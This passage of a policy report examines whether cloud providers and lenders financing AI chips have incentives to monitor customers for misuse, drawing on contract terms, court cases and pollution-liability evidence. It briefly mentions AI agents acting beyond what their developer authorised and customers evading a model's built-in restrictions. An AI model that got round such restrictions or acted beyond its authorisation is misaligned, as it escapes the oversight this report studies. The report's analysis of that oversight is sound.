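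Customers who dislike inspection or have something to hide can move to a laxer provider. But Ramzanali notes that moving large datasets takes a long time and that providers charge fees for taking data out. A customer with years left on a take-or-pay contract would also have to keep paying after leaving. Providers therefore risk losing business mainly when a contract comes up for renewal or when a new customer is choosing between them.

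### Acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy is the part of a cloud contract that lists forbidden uses and what the provider may do about them. The policies that the four companies publish for all customers differ more on suspension than on forbidden uses.

| Provider | Terms specific to AI | Investigation | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | None in the general policy | May investigate suspected breaches | Immediately on notice, including for a security risk to any third party |
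| Microsoft | Bans evading a model's built-in restrictions and stealing its weights | May run automated classifiers on its AI services | Only as far as reasonably necessary, with notice unless the matter is urgent |
| Google | States that the policy covers AI agents | Uses algorithms to flag suspicious projects | May suspend or terminate the service |
| CoreWeave | None | Has a right but no obligation | At its good-faith discretion |

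AWS's policy (2021) is a list of six short prohibitions. CoreWeave's is much longer, but both date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft and Google have updated theirs more recently. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a November 2026 clarification of its terms on responsible AI use.

Newer terms don't necessarily protect outsiders better. Microsoft's AI-specific bans, for example, mostly protect Microsoft. Customers may not extract its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), bypass the instructions that restrict the models, or use the service to copy a product. These are sensible rules against theft and tampering, but they don't mention customers who train their own hazardous models on rented chips.

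AWS, Microsoft and CoreWeave all expressly forbid customers from breaking into other people's systems. Google's equivalent ban covers only its own services and equipment, but customers who attacked someone else would normally breach its bans on illegal activity and malicious software. Prohibited weapons work is also illegal almost by definition. None of the four companies' general policies expressly forbids developing dangerous AI without safeguards, which is legal in many places. CoreWeave could perhaps rely on its ban on activities "harmful to others", which is broad enough to cover nearly anything.

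Microsoft and AWS have separate rules for their AI services, and Google publishes examples of how its policy applies to AI agents. But customers who rent bare chips fall mainly under the general policy, and they are also the customers whose work the provider knows least about.

CoreWeave's old policy deals surprisingly well with AI agents that do things their developer never authorised. It lets CoreWeave suspend a customer even if the breach was unintentional. It also forbids security research on CoreWeave's services without the company's written consent. A developer might therefore have to ask before testing a model's hacking skills on rented chips, and CoreWeave would hear about a risky workload before it started.

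None of the four companies promises to look for misuse. CoreWeave "reserves the right, but has no obligation, to investigate", and AWS "may" do so. This wording lets a provider ignore a suspicion without breaking its own rules. Even so, Google's *Policy violations FAQ* says that Google uses algorithms to find projects that appear malicious or spammy and then sends a warning. This suits fraud and network abuse, where the signs are familiar and the provider checks thousands of small accounts in the same way.

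AWS also makes its customers do some of the enforcement. When it decides whether a customer has broken its policy, it may consider what the customer does to prevent and remove prohibited activity. Its agreement also requires customers to suspend any of their users they know are breaking the rules. A company that resells AI services therefore puts its own account at risk if it doesn't police its users.

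### The agreement with Meta

Large customers can negotiate different terms. Meta, for example, signed a *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave in December 2023 that sets the general terms for each of Meta's orders and lasts until the last order ends. It probably covers the orders behind CoreWeave's 2026 loans. The agreement allows for such loans by treating it as unreasonable for Meta to refuse to let CoreWeave transfer an order to a financing affiliate that passes Meta's supplier checks.

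Meta must follow CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, and violating it breaches the agreement. Meta is therefore formally bound by the same rules as CoreWeave's other customers, but CoreWeave's options for detecting a breach and responding to it are different.

| Question | Standard terms | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| May CoreWeave read information to check for breaches of its terms? | Yes | Not among the listed reasons |
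| May it read information to protect the public? | Yes | Not among the listed reasons |
| May it suspend service for misuse? | Yes, immediately | Not among the reasons listed in the main text |
| When can it end the contract for misuse? | At the end of that month | After a redacted number of days, if Meta hasn't fixed a material breach |
| Who pays for the unused part of the contract? | CoreWeave refunds it, after recalculating past use at on-demand rates | Meta still owes it, less what CoreWeave earns by renting out the servers again |

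CoreWeave's contract with Meta allows it to obtain and disclose information to comply with court orders, answer support requests, investigate risks to its own systems, and deal with "fraud, security or technical issues". An attack from Meta's servers on an outside company might count as a security issue, though the surrounding wording suggests that the parties mainly had CoreWeave's own systems in mind. CoreWeave must also give Meta reasonable notice, where the law allows it, so that Meta can ask a court to intervene. This is a fair protection, but a dishonest customer would use the time to delete evidence.

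CoreWeave has also promised not to access, use or share the data that Meta puts on the servers, except to provide the service or comply with the law. It may collect statistics about how Meta uses the service, so ordinary telemetry is allowed, but its clear right to use those statistics internally covers only those that don't identify Meta or its users. CoreWeave can certainly use them to plan its power supply, but it is doubtful that it can use them to single out one of Meta's workloads for investigation.

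The main text of CoreWeave's agreement with Meta allows CoreWeave to suspend service for emergency maintenance, to protect its own network or its suppliers' systems, and in response to government orders, but doesn't list harm to anyone else as a reason. The acceptable use policy, which is an exhibit to the agreement, lets CoreWeave suspend any customer that breaks it, so CoreWeave could argue that it has both sets of rights. Meta could reply that the main text prevails over exhibits if they conflict. Individual orders prevail over both and may contain different terms. A manager who needed to stop an attack within an hour wouldn't want to depend on CoreWeave winning that argument.

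CoreWeave's agreement with Meta treats late payments more harshly than misuse. After a redacted number of late payments within a redacted period, CoreWeave may end the agreement without giving Meta another chance to fix the problem. The agreement has no such rule for misuse, however serious or frequent.

The agreement also bars CoreWeave from making statements to regulators, the press or other third parties about a security incident or Meta's information without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires it. The clause on access to information allows some disclosures to government, but only after notice. A CoreWeave engineer who noticed something alarming would therefore have few ways to report it outside the company.

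CoreWeave redacted several terms of its contract with Meta that affect its incentives: the time Meta has to fix a breach, the caps on each side's liability, and the list of outsiders' claims for which Meta must compensate CoreWeave. If that list includes claims by victims of misuse, CoreWeave has less to fear from lawsuits and less reason to monitor. AWS's standard agreement covers such claims by requiring customers to compensate AWS for outsiders' claims about their use of its services.

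Most of these terms are what a careful company would want from a supplier that holds its data, and nothing in them suggests that Meta misuses compute. But an AI developer with weaker safeguards and an equally large order could ask for the same terms.

### Dependence on one or two tenants

CoreWeave relies heavily on a few customers, and the financing vehicles behind its March and May 2026 loans rely on only one or two customers each. Meta's April 2026 order alone, worth $21 billion, would bring in roughly $3 billion a year if the payments are even.

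Dropping one customer costs a provider 0.01% of its revenue if it has 10,000 equal customers, but half if it has two. The income lost by cutting off a large tenant, $G$ in the monitoring inequality, can easily exceed any loss from the misuse.

The Meta agreement seems to answer this objection. If CoreWeave ends it over a breach that Meta hasn't fixed, Meta must pay all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns from renting out the servers again. CoreWeave would then lose nothing, and $G$ would be close to zero. By contrast, CoreWeave has to refund a small customer on standard terms.

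In practice, CoreWeave couldn't count on that money arriving in time. Meta would very likely deny that it had committed a material breach, and a court might take years to decide. Meanwhile, the loan terms could put the vehicle in default and let lenders demand repayment. CoreWeave would also lose any chance of Meta's next order, which no contract guarantees. Other large developers might worry that CoreWeave would treat them the same way.

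Large customers also depend on their cloud providers. Meta can't quickly replace several data centres full of working GPUs, especially when chips are scarce, so CoreWeave has some bargaining power in a dispute. A provider with two large customers can also assign engineers to each and speak to the customer's staff every day, which makes monitoring cheaper and more likely to succeed than automated checks on thousands of strangers. Such a provider may therefore be better placed to notice misuse by a large customer, but it has more reason to settle the matter informally. A phone call may be enough if the customer's managers didn't know about the misuse.

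### Providers that own part of a customer

Some hyperscalers own shares in the developers that rent their chips. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A stake changes both sides of the calculation. Let $E$ be the value of the stake, $h$ the fraction of it that the provider loses if misuse continues and causes an accident, and $r$ the fraction it loses by cutting off the developer's compute. The provider's net gain from stopping the misuse is then

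$$(L - G) + (h - r) \times E$$

Suppose $L$ is $0.4 billion and $G$ is $0.3 billion, as in the earlier example, and the stake is worth $20 billion. If an accident would reduce the stake's value by 10% and a cut-off would reduce it by 5%, the provider's gain from acting rises from $0.1 billion to $1.1 billion. If the cut-off would instead reduce the value by 15% because it would delay an important model, the provider loses $0.9 billion by acting.

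A stake in a developer makes a cloud provider care more about accidents, but it doesn't reliably make the provider stricter. The provider gains from the developer's growth through both rent and the value of its shares. This gives it a reason to tolerate a developer that takes risks to release models sooner, as long as an accident seems unlikely or would be hard to trace back. But cutting off one of the developer's users hardly affects growth, so $r$ is close to zero and the stake adds to the case for acting.

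A cloud provider that owns shares in an AI developer can raise a concern privately with the developer's managers, who may take it more seriously than they would if the provider owned no shares. It also has less reason than other providers to make the concern public, because publicity would reduce the value of its shares.

### Monitoring by AI developers

AI developers generally have stronger commercial reasons to monitor their users than cloud providers have to monitor developers. The developer's name is on the model, so a scandal over its misuse directly harms the developer's reputation. A developer that sells access itself can also read the prompts and outputs.

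Anthropic also loses very little by acting. Forrester gives the price of Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A user who sent 10 million tokens and received 2 million in a month would pay $200. Banning that user would cost Anthropic that monthly revenue, and refusing a single request would cost it almost nothing. Forrester reported that Anthropic could also divert queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

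Amazon Bedrock offers several developers' models on one cloud, and its monitoring differs considerably by developer. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* told customers that the checks were fully automated, that nobody reviewed prompts or outputs, and that AWS didn't store them. A later version, for AWS's European cloud, has different rules for different models. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic, and it exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some customers can avoid retention temporarily or altogether.

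AWS's reputation is at stake whichever model a customer picks, so its own interests don't easily explain why it monitors some models differently from others. The models' capabilities may explain some of the differences. But Anthropic tells customers that its policies "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds, which suggests that AWS started keeping and reviewing this traffic because the developer demanded it. On Bedrock, then, the developer can insist on monitoring that AWS carries out, though AWS doesn't share the stored records with developers.

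This arrangement leaves out customers who download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips. No developer sees their prompts, and the cloud provider usually can't read them.

It also leaves out the developer itself. A developer that bans a user for asking about malware may still train a dangerous model too quickly, or let its own agents run with too little supervision. The company that supplies its chips is one of the few outsiders that could notice. But the developer is one of that company's largest customers, perhaps under terms like Meta's, and the company may own part of the developer.

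### Opposition to customer identification in 2023

In 2023 the US government was preparing a rule that would have required cloud companies to collect identifying information from their customers, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. Large providers opposed it. This suggests that their main fear was not losing business to laxer rivals, since the rule would have bound those rivals too.

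The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* describes a report that a White House advisory committee, whose members included Microsoft, approved unanimously. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, wrote it with Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, though Amazon stressed that Schmidt did so as a member of the committee. The committee argued that the rule would do "more harm than good" because sophisticated hackers would get around it, criminals would trade more in false identities, honest customers would lose privacy, allies would object, and Chinese cloud providers would gain business.

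The point about sophisticated hackers is probably right for foreign intelligence services, which can set up convincing front companies. It's less persuasive for ordinary criminals, who would at least face more expense and delay. Bryson Bort, the founder of a security company, told The Record that identification "adds a step" without solving the problem, which seems a fair summary. The fear of Chinese competition is a version of the argument about laxer rivals, since an American rule wouldn't bind Chinese providers.

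The committee also warned that liability and cost would discourage smaller firms from investigating whether their networks hosted harmful activity. This is a serious concern, because a firm that must act on what it finds can have a reason not to look. But it is a reason to design the duty carefully, perhaps by protecting firms that investigate and report, rather than to have no duty.

Cost was presumably a large part of the objection. The Record reported expert estimates that the rule could cost the industry billions of dollars, and Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration official, compared this with the billions that banks spent on similar checks after 2001. Ramzanali puts US cloud revenue in 2023 at $320 billion, so every $3.2 billion in costs would have equaled about 1% of that year's revenue. That is a substantial expense for a check that brings in no new customers, though the industry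 could have afforded it.

Supporters of the rule criticized the report. A senior official said that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a government commission on cybersecurity, called the report disappointing and worried that it would be "hard to tell the cloud computing industry to do anything". The committee preferred a public-private task force on security practices and closer cooperation between companies and government agencies, neither of which would have required providers to check their customers.

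The industry took this position when the main concern was hackers who rent ordinary servers by the thousand, so it may not apply to AI compute. Ramzanali was still urging Congress to require customer identification in September 2025. The cost objection hardly applies to the largest AI customers. Meta has already promised CoreWeave in their agreement that it has identified itself accurately, and checking that would cost almost nothing compared with a contract worth billions.

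## Legal liability for what customers and borrowers do

If a criminal uses rented chips to break into a hospital's network, the hospital can sue the criminal, who is probably anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Its lawyers would rather sue the cloud provider or the provider's lenders. The rules of secondary liability, which can make one party pay for another's wrong, determine whether they can. These rules also determine how much of the harm to outsiders a provider or lender must pay for, and therefore how much either gains from monitoring.

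In the United States, a cloud provider that only rents out chips currently faces little risk of liability for what its customers do, and an ordinary lender faces even less for what its borrowers do.

### Claims against cloud providers

The leading US case, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), concerns social media. On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their sites to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

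The family had shown that ISIS committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some role in its activities, but not that the companies knowingly and substantially assisted the attack. The justices considered knowledge and assistance together, so a weaker showing of one required a stronger showing of the other. They saw the companies' conduct as mostly a failure to act, and noted that the family had identified no duty to stop serving customers after discovering that those customers were using a service for illicit ends.

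A cloud provider could quote that last point in its defence, but its position might be weaker than Twitter's. Nobody alleged that ISIS had planned the Reina attack on the companies' sites, whereas rented chips could be the tool that carries out a cyberattack. Twitter also had the same distant relationship with ISIS as with its other users, while a neocloud may build a data centre for one tenant and talk to its engineers every day. If the neocloud's staff knew about a particular attack and kept the servers running, a court might well find that they had helped knowingly and substantially. Without that knowledge, the claim would probably fail. (*Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute, but the justices relied on general principles of aiding and abetting, so it is likely to influence other cases.)

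Copyright law used to be stricter. Music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers who repeatedly downloaded pirated songs. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of alleged infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had supplied a service knowing that some customers would use it to infringe copyright.

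In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company now commits contributory infringement only if it induces customers to infringe or provides a service tailored to infringement, so knowing about the infringement isn't enough. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) notes that the majority seemed to reject the older test, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

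GPUs have many lawful uses, so a provider that rents them out without promoting piracy should pass the new test easily. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make lawsuits against AI companies harder to win too. The decision isn't binding outside copyright, but together with *Taamneh* it shows that the Supreme Court is reluctant to make companies police their customers unless Congress requires it.

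A company can also be vicariously liable for copyright infringement it doesn't know about, if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The appeals court cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A take-or-pay contract looks similar, since the customer owes the same rent for any workload. Hourly rental is less clear, because a customer who infringes for longer pays more.

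Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services a separate defence by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This protects a cloud provider that hosts a customer's defamatory website. It probably doesn't protect a provider against a claim that it supplied the computing power for a break-in, because that claim isn't about publishing. The statute also doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it couldn't protect Cox.

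It is less clear whether Section 230 protects companies that host models, because it covers information from "another" source, and a company whose model writes attack code has arguably helped to create that code. The Supreme Court decided *Taamneh* without settling how far Section 230 reaches (Paul, Weiss, 2023).

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal content or activity it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it knows. For damages claims, it also loses this exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A sufficiently precise complaint can give it this knowledge. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor the information they store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity, but authorities can still order a provider to deal with a specific case.

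The Act's preamble gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. But the exemption covers information that a service stores for its customer, so a court might decide that it doesn't cover harm done by running the customer's programs. Article 18 matters more for dangerous uses of compute, because it requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening somebody's life or safety to tell the authorities promptly. This duty applies only once the provider suspects such a crime, so a provider that doesn't monitor how customers use its service is unlikely to face it.

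### How knowledge tests discourage looking

US courts faced this problem in two cases involving early online services. CompuServe didn't review what users posted on its forums, and in 1991 a court decided that it wasn't liable for a defamatory post it knew nothing about. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and removed offensive posts, and in 1995 another court treated it as a publisher that could be liable for posts it had missed. Moderating posts had left Prodigy more exposed to liability than CompuServe. Congress passed Section 230 largely to undo that result, and the law also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

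The legal tests differ in how they treat a provider that chooses not to look:

| Test | What makes the provider liable | Does it help not to look? |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | Knowing and substantial assistance | Yes, unless the provider deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion |
| Contributory copyright infringement after *Cox* | Inducing infringement, or a service tailored to it | No, since knowledge alone does no damage |
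| Vicarious copyright infringement | Direct profit, plus the right and ability to supervise | No, but it may help to give up the right to supervise |
| EU hosting exemption | Failing to act after learning of illegal activity | Yes, until somebody sends a precise complaint |

The exception for deliberate avoidance is narrow. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A neocloud that has never installed a detection system usually has no particular suspicion to avoid confirming.

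Under a knowledge test, higher damages don't necessarily produce more monitoring. Take the earlier example of an owner with $1.0 billion of equity and a monitoring system that costs $5 million a year. If the owner is liable only for misuse that it knew about, then it can avoid all liability by not monitoring, whether the damages are $1 billion or $10 billion. Monitoring would create a new risk as well. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance each year that the owner's staff see the signs of serious misuse and wrongly dismiss them. A court that later held the owner to have known could take all its equity, which adds an expected $0.5 million a year to the cost of monitoring. (The 0.05% is invented.)

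Legislators can protect companies that monitor their customers. Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets hosting services investigate voluntarily and in good faith without losing, for that reason alone, their exemption from liability for what users store. The protection is partial, because a service that finds something illegal must still act on it or face liability.

Under *Cox*, an internet provider can read every complaint it receives without becoming liable for contributory infringement, so it has no legal reason to stay ignorant, but it also has no legal reason to act on the complaints. Congress had offered providers protection from copyright damages if they adopted a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers, among other conditions. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed that Cox should win but not with the majority's reasoning, warned that providers would have little reason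 to keep meeting those conditions, since the protection only matters to a company that could otherwise be held liable.

### Lenders and control

A lender is further from the harm than a provider and usually knows less about it. Victims occasionally sue lenders, and Mayer Brown (2023) lists banks among the legitimate businesses that have faced claims for aiding terrorism. But lending on ordinary terms rarely makes a US lender liable for what the borrower does. The risk rises when the lender starts to run the borrower's business, for example by choosing its managers or deciding which bills it pays.

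Other countries may put more weight on knowledge. In France, lenders can be liable for damage from projects they fund, depending on their involvement and their awareness of the risks, according to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025). A French lender that asks detailed questions about a borrower's customers might therefore increase its risk of liability.

US pollution law is the best test of what happens when lenders do face liability. A 1980 statute known as CERCLA, or Superfund, makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up. They are liable even if they obeyed every rule, and one party may have to pay the whole bill. In 1995 the average clean-up cost $25 to $30 million. The statute exempts a lender that holds an interest in the site mainly as security and doesn't participate in managing it, but the original text didn't define participation.

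Several courts decided that a lender participated only if it became involved in day-to-day operations. *United States v. Fleet Factors* went much further. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp*, Fleet Factors had advanced money to a cloth-printing company, Swainsboro Print Works, which went out of business in 1981. Fleet seized some of the stock and equipment, and hired one firm to auction it and another to remove what didn't sell. In 1984 government inspectors found asbestos debris and several hundred drums of hazardous chemicals at the plant. According to American Banker's *Ruling Guides Lenders in Preserving Exemption from Cleanup Liability*, Fleet refused to clean up, so the government cleaned the site itself and sued Fleet for the cost.

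In 1990 the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, allowed the case to go to trial. It said that a lender could be liable if its role in the borrower's financial management was large enough to indicate "a capacity to influence" how the borrower treated hazardous waste, even if the lender never used that capacity. Most secured lenders can inspect a site and threaten to call in the loan, so the ruling potentially covered many of them. According to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Managing Lender Liability* (2025), banks warned that they would become reluctant to lend even to borrowers with no obvious pollution problem.

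The Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule in 1992 to reassure lenders, but another appeals court struck it down because the agency had no power to decide who was liable. Congress settled the matter in the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act of 1996. Under the Act, a lender participates in management if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or controls the business as a manager would, but not merely because it has the capacity to influence a site. The Act also lists things a lender can safely do, including writing environmental covenants, inspecting the site, giving advice and renegotiating the loan.

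CoreWeave's May 2026 chip loan gives its lenders the right to block the end of a customer contract. A court following the 1996 approach would ignore that right if the lenders never used it. But suppose CoreWeave reported serious misuse and asked for consent to drop the customer, and the lenders refused because they wanted the rent. They would know about the harm and would have used their power to prolong it, which seems much closer to aiding and abetting than ordinary lending does. The clause that protects the lenders financially could therefore create legal risk for them, although no court has decided such a case.

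Lenders who take over a cluster after a default, as xAI's lenders may, would run even more risk because they or their contractor would be operating the machines and choosing tenants. In *Fleet Factors*, the trial court thought that Fleet's activities around the auction might be enough to make it liable, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp*. The 1996 statute lets lenders foreclose on polluted property and keep their exemption if they try to sell it reasonably soon, but lenders who seize AI chips have no equivalent protection.

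### Evidence from the 1996 change

Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, used the 1996 statute to measure how lender liability affects borrowers. The statute freed lenders to plants in the 11th Circuit from a liability that most lenders elsewhere had never clearly faced. If lenders had been making borrowers more careful, plants in the 11th Circuit should have become less careful after 1996 compared with other plants.

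The sample covered 3,400 factories belonging to 1,200 firms between 1992 and 1999, of which 250 factories were in the 11th Circuit. Bellon matched environmental records with confidential census data, then compared how pollution changed in the two groups, allowing for differences between industries, chemicals and firms. Relative to factories elsewhere, those in the 11th Circuit changed as follows:

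| Outcome | Change after 1996 |
|---|---|
| On-site pollution covered by the clean-up law | Up about 13% |
| Chance of at least one hazardous-waste violation in a year | Up 2.5 percentage points, in a sample where the average was about 12% |
| Pollution reduction built into the production process | Down 37% |
| Air pollution not covered by the clean-up law | No measurable change |
| Production | No measurable change |
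| Employment | Up 2% |

(The draft's abstract says that violations rose by 17.54%. Its detailed results attach that number to a different outcome, the chance that a plant released a chemical on site at all.)

The most telling result is that air pollution did not rise. It probably would have if factories had been producing more or the region's regulators had become less strict. Only the pollution that lenders were no longer liable for went up. The increase was larger at firms with more debt, at firms closer to bankruptcy, and for more toxic chemicals, which is where a lender worried about clean-up costs would have focused its monitoring.

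This is fairly strong evidence that lenders had been influencing borrowers. However, all the affected factories were in one judicial circuit, so some other change in Alabama, Florida and Georgia could have contributed. Bellon checked 12 measures of state taxes, finances and economic activity, and found no sign of one. The 2021 draft also lacked good data on the loans, so Bellon inferred monitoring from the pattern of pollution.

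A later version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), partly fills this gap. It finds that lenders facing more liability charged borrowers more, which gave firms a financial reason to pollute less. Lenders may also have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, since a borrower has to satisfy the lender again at each renewal. The 2026 version estimates that investment in pollution reduction fell by 14.7%, compared with 37% in the draft, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

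Lenders also respond when only the borrower is at legal risk. Nobile (2025) studied 5,264 loans to 329 firms and found that firms facing climate lawsuits paid significantly more to borrow. This is weaker evidence of monitoring than the pollution results, because a lender can charge a sued firm more without trying to prevent further lawsuits.

Parent companies seem to behave in a similar way. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that after a Supreme Court decision better protected some parents from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9%. This is relevant to CoreWeave, which has far more control over its financing vehicles than a lender does.

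*Fleet Factors* was unusual because a lender couldn't avoid liability by staying ignorant. Having influence was enough to make it liable, so it might as well use that influence. The 1996 statute made inspections legally safe but removed much of the reason to carry them out, and Bellon found that pollution rose. Protecting companies that monitor voluntarily, as Article 7 does in the EU, may similarly achieve little if they gain nothing from monitoring.

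### Why full lender liability can backfire

Before Bellon's study, theory had given no clear prediction. Rohan Pitchford argued in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) that making lenders pay for all the harm could increase the number of accidents. In the model, an accident bankrupts the firm, the lender can't observe how careful the firm is, and lenders compete until they only break even. Write $I$ for the loan, $p$ for the chance of an accident, and $V$ for the damages the lender must pay if one occurs. If an accident leaves nothing to seize and interest is otherwise zero, the lender must charge a repayment $R$ of

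$$R = \frac{I + pV}{1 - p}$$

The owner pays this only when there is no accident, because an accident leaves the owner with nothing. Liability therefore makes success less profitable for the owner without making failure any worse, so the owner has less to gain from avoiding an accident.

In another invented example, a project needs a $100 million loan and earns $150 million if there is no accident. An accident would do $200 million of harm to outsiders. The owner can cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% by spending $1.8 million on care. If the lender isn't liable and expects the owner to take care, it requires a repayment of $105.3 million, which leaves the owner $44.7 million if the project succeeds. Care makes the owner 5 percentage points more likely to keep that money, which is worth $2.2 million, so the owner pays for it.

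If the lender is liable for the full $200 million, it must charge $115.8 million even if it expects the owner to take care. Care is then worth only $1.7 million to the owner, who stops paying for it. The lender realises this and raises its charge to $133.3 million, and the project goes ahead with twice the chance of an accident.

The result depends on the lender being unable to see whether the owner is careful. If it could see, it would charge a careful owner $115.8 million and a careless one $133.3 million. The owner would then take care, because it would expect to keep $30.7 million with care and $15.0 million without it. Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont reached the related conclusion in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1997) that full liability works well when the bank has the same information as the firm, but partial liability can be better when the firm's conduct is hidden.

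Competition between lenders also affects how well liability works. A lender with strong bargaining power can reward a careful owner by charging less when no accident occurs, and liability gives it a reason to do so. edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* reports research that recommends fairly low lender liability where banks compete hard, and fairly high liability where they don't. In chip lending, liability would therefore be riskier for Meta-backed loans, which attract many investors, than for loans to small neoclouds with few willing lenders. But a rule that varied with the state of the loan market would be hard to write.

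Bellon's results go against Pitchford's prediction, which suggests that lenders to factories could see enough, or had enough bargaining power, to make liability work. One explanation is that a lender can punish a firm for a small spill before something worse happens, as long as the spill doesn't bankrupt the firm and the firm can't hide it. For a cloud provider, the nearest equivalent to small spills is the complaints it receives about attacks and spam from its network. No visible term in CoreWeave's May loan agreement specifically requires the company to show these complaints to its lenders, so they would be closer to the uninformed lender in Pitchford's model than to the banks in Bellon's data.

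### Money laundering and excessive reporting

Banks already monitor their customers under legal pressure. In the US they must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering, and they risk heavy fines if they don't. Előd Takáts, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), showed how these fines can make the reports less useful. A bank that monitors a transaction still can't be sure whether it is criminal, and it can't easily prove afterwards how suspicious the transaction looked. As fines rise, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that look less and less suspicious, until the authorities can't tell which reports matter.

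A similar rule for cloud providers could have the same effect. Suppose filing a report costs a provider $1,000 and the fine for failing to report a guilty customer is $F$. The provider will report any customer whose chance of guilt is above $1{,}000 / F$. Of its 10,000 customers, 20 have a 20% chance of guilt each, 480 have a 1.25% chance, and 9,500 have a 0.02% chance. The authorities can investigate 100 reports and have no way to rank them.

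| Fine | Customers reported | Expected number guilty among them | Expected number the authorities catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| $100,000 | 500 | 10 | 2 |
| $10 million | 10,000 | 12 | 0.1 |

When the fine is highest, the provider hands over its whole customer list, which doesn't show who is dangerous. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would report only real suspicions.

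The problem would be much less severe for the largest AI customers. If the duty to report applied only to customers renting thousands of chips, a provider might have a few dozen of them, and the authorities could read every report. The problem would be worst for small customers, whose workloads are hardest to tell apart. The telemetry classifier flagged about three innocent jobs for every real training run, which suggests that automated reports could accumulate quickly.

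US law also protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file, and forbids them to tell the customer about those reports. A cloud provider that voluntarily reported a suspicion could breach its contract, as CoreWeave might if it reported Meta. Their agreement makes exceptions for what the law requires, so a legal duty to report would let CoreWeave's engineers disclose a suspicion without breaching it.

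### Whether providers and lenders would make good gatekeepers

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) set out when the law should make a private party prevent other people's wrongdoing. A gatekeeper is somebody who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman thought the approach suitable when direct penalties don't deter serious misconduct and gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to stop it. Gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers would prefer to go elsewhere, and legal rules must be able to make them detect it at a reasonable cost.

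The case for using cloud providers is good on the first two points. A court can't easily punish a foreign hacker or collect $10 billion from a small AI developer, and a provider has limited reasons of its own to investigate a paying customer. A provider can stop a customer more reliably when the customer needs more chips. Someone who needs a few dozen can rent them from another company the same day, but few providers can supply 20,000 of the newest chips, so a developer that loses access to them might wait a long time for replacements.

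Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who exclude wrongdoers at the door, from "chaperones", who watch over a continuing relationship. A cloud provider can be both, but a lender is mainly a bouncer. It can refuse to finance chips for a particular customer, and it can demand that the chips' owner write protections into the customer's contract, but it can't stop an attack. A lender has the most power before the chips arrive, when there is no conduct to observe. It has a lot of influence at that stage because chip vehicles rely heavily on debt, and Bellon found that lender liability made the most difference at heavily indebted firms.

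The difficulty of detecting harm is the weakest part of the case, and the main difference between AI compute and a polluted factory. The drums at Swainsboro were still there three years after the plant closed, and anyone who opened the door could see them. US law also requires many factories to report their toxic releases each year, so a bank can look up how much its borrower pollutes. Chips keep no trace of a cyberattack after the server is wiped. The damage occurs on another company's network, and the victim must trace the attack through internet addresses to the provider, then persuade the provider to identify the customer.

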